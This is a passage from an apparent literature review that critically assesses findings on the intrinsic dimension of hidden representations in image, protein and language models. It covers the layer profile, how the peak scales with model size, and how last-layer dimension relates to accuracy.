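Cheng and colleagues propose that an earlier peak is associated with better prediction. Across 15 combinations of model and text, they found a rank correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.01) between the layer where the peak begins and the model's average next-token surprisal, which is lower when prediction is better. But the combinations involve only five models, and the results for one model on three texts are not independent. With five independent points, even a rank correlation of 0.9 would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Joshi and colleagues report that larger models tend to peak earlier,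 which is consistent with this proposal but doesn't test the link with prediction.

### The height of the peak

The absolute height of the peak did not replicate. On ImageNet photographs, intrinsic dimension peaks at 100 to 120 in image classifiers but at 25 to 32 in iGPT. Valeriani and colleagues suggest that part of the gap comes from layer width, which is 512 in the smallest iGPT and between ten thousand and a million in much of a convolutional network.

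Several other differences could contribute. iGPT received images at most 64 pixels wide, with only 512 possible colours. Valeriani and colleagues also averaged the tokens of each image. In a test on a convolutional network, averaging over positions lowered the estimates, especially in the early layers, but kept the general shape of the profile. Heights from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the photographs come from the same source.

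The low points agree somewhat better. At the dip after its first peak, iGPT has an estimated dimension of about 22, within the range of 12 to 25 for the last hidden layer of the classifiers. The protein plateau of 5 to 7 is close to the 6 to 12 that Facco and colleagues obtained in 2019 from distances between aligned protein sequences, without a neural network. These matches are loose, since the classifier range is wide and the protein ranges barely overlap, but they involve different architectures and, for the proteins, a different way of measuring distance. The estimates are also in the range where TwoNN is most accurate.

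### Growth with model size

Whether larger models have higher peaks depends on the family. The TwoNN estimates are:

| Family | Parameters | Peak | Growth per tenfold increase in parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESM-2 | 35 million, 650 million, 3 billion | 20, 25, 32 | 28% |
| iGPT | 76 million, 455 million, 1.4 billion | 25, 28, 32 | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million, 1.5 billion | 19.2, 20.2 | 5% |
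| OPT | 125 million, 1.3 billion | 19.5, 20.9 | 7% |
| Pythia | 160 million, 1 billion | 21.7, 22.1 | 2% |

The first two rows come from Valeriani and colleagues and the others from Mabrok. With 1,800 points, TwoNN has a sampling error of about ±5%, or about one unit at these peaks. The growth in GPT-2, OPT and Pythia is therefore about as large as the error or smaller. MLE, which is less noisy, gives increases of 10% to 17% between the smaller and larger model in each family. The peaks in these language models probably do grow, but much less than in ESM-2.

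The increase in iGPT could also come from image size, because the smallest model received images 32 pixels wide, the middle one 48 and the largest 64. Sharper images contain more detail, which could raise the estimate even if network size had no effect. ESM-2 doesn't have this problem, since all three sizes received the same protein sequences, although the larger versions also have wider layers.

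Cheng and colleagues compared Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and found that the peak grew with size, much more between the two smaller models than between the two larger ones. They concluded that layer width matters little, because they took the two smaller models to have the same width, 4,096. But Joshi and colleagues list the width of the 2.8-billion model as 2,560. If that is correct, the width grows by 60% in the first step and by 25% in the second, so the peak grows more where the width grows more. Cheng and colleagues' argument against an effect of width would then fail, although this doesn't show that width causes the peak to grow.

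The second step, from 6.9 to 12 billion parameters, is also less certain because Cheng and colleagues used closer neighbours for the largest model (the nearer one was the 16th instead of the 32nd). This may overstate the already small increase.

### Last-layer dimension and accuracy

The claim that low dimension near the output predicts accuracy is separate from the shape of the profile, and it has replicated less well. Ansuini and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between dimension and error across 14 classifiers, and 0.99 within the five ResNets. Random scatter is unlikely to have created the 0.94 correlation, because each dimension estimate averaged 100 values from random samples of training photographs.

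Layer width can't explain the pattern among the ResNets. The three deepest have lower estimates than the other two, even though their last hidden layers are wider (2,048 units versus 512). Depth is a more plausible alternative explanation, because deeper ResNets are more accurate and also have more layers in which to reduce the dimension. The 14 networks also come from only three families, so they provide fewer than 14 independent comparisons.

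Retraining one architecture avoids these problems, and across the 50 trainings of VGG-16 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the correlation between dimension and accuracy was −0.003. The 50 networks were almost equally accurate, so this result doesn't refute a link between the two. But the estimate could not be used to tell which of two trainings of the same network was better, a task for which a measure that needs no test data would be especially useful.

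Ansuini and colleagues also tracked the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer during the early training of this architecture. The estimate dropped at first and then slowly rose. Earlier work had treated a rising dimension as a warning of overfitting, but this network did not overfit substantially.

Yu and colleagues found a similar correlation in vision models, although its strength depends on the neighbourhood scale. This is partial support from another laboratory.

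In language models, the relationship between dimension and accuracy varies from task to task. Joshi and colleagues compared accuracy with the dimension of the last layer's update. For six Llama models, the correlation was negative (lower dimension went with higher accuracy) on all nine datasets, but it ranged from −0.02 to −0.72. They concluded that the correlation disappeared when they included every model that performed better than guessing.

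Their own figures are less uniform. The correlation was −0.66 and −0.81 on two sets of film reviews and −0.75 on one set of questions about cause and effect, but between −0.28 and 0.25 on the other six datasets. On a second set of questions about cause and effect, Llama 3 8B Instruct had an estimated dimension of 15 and answered 85% correctly, Llama 2 7B had an estimate of 20 and answered 63% correctly, and Mistral 7B had an estimate of 28 and answered 80% correctly.

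Joshi and colleagues also varied the prompt while keeping the model fixed. Adding worked examples generally lowered the dimension at the last layer, and in larger Pythia models doing arithmetic it usually improved accuracy too. Dimension and accuracy therefore seem related within a single network, but prompts also become more alike if they share the same examples, which could lower the estimate whether or not the answers improve.

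Weak evidence suggests the opposite relationship at the peak. Cheng and colleagues found that language models with higher peaks tended to predict the next token better. The rank correlation between peak height and surprise was −0.46 (p = 0.09), based on the same five models as their result about depth. High dimension in the middle and low dimension at the end could both accompany good performance, but none of these studies tested both in the same set of networks.
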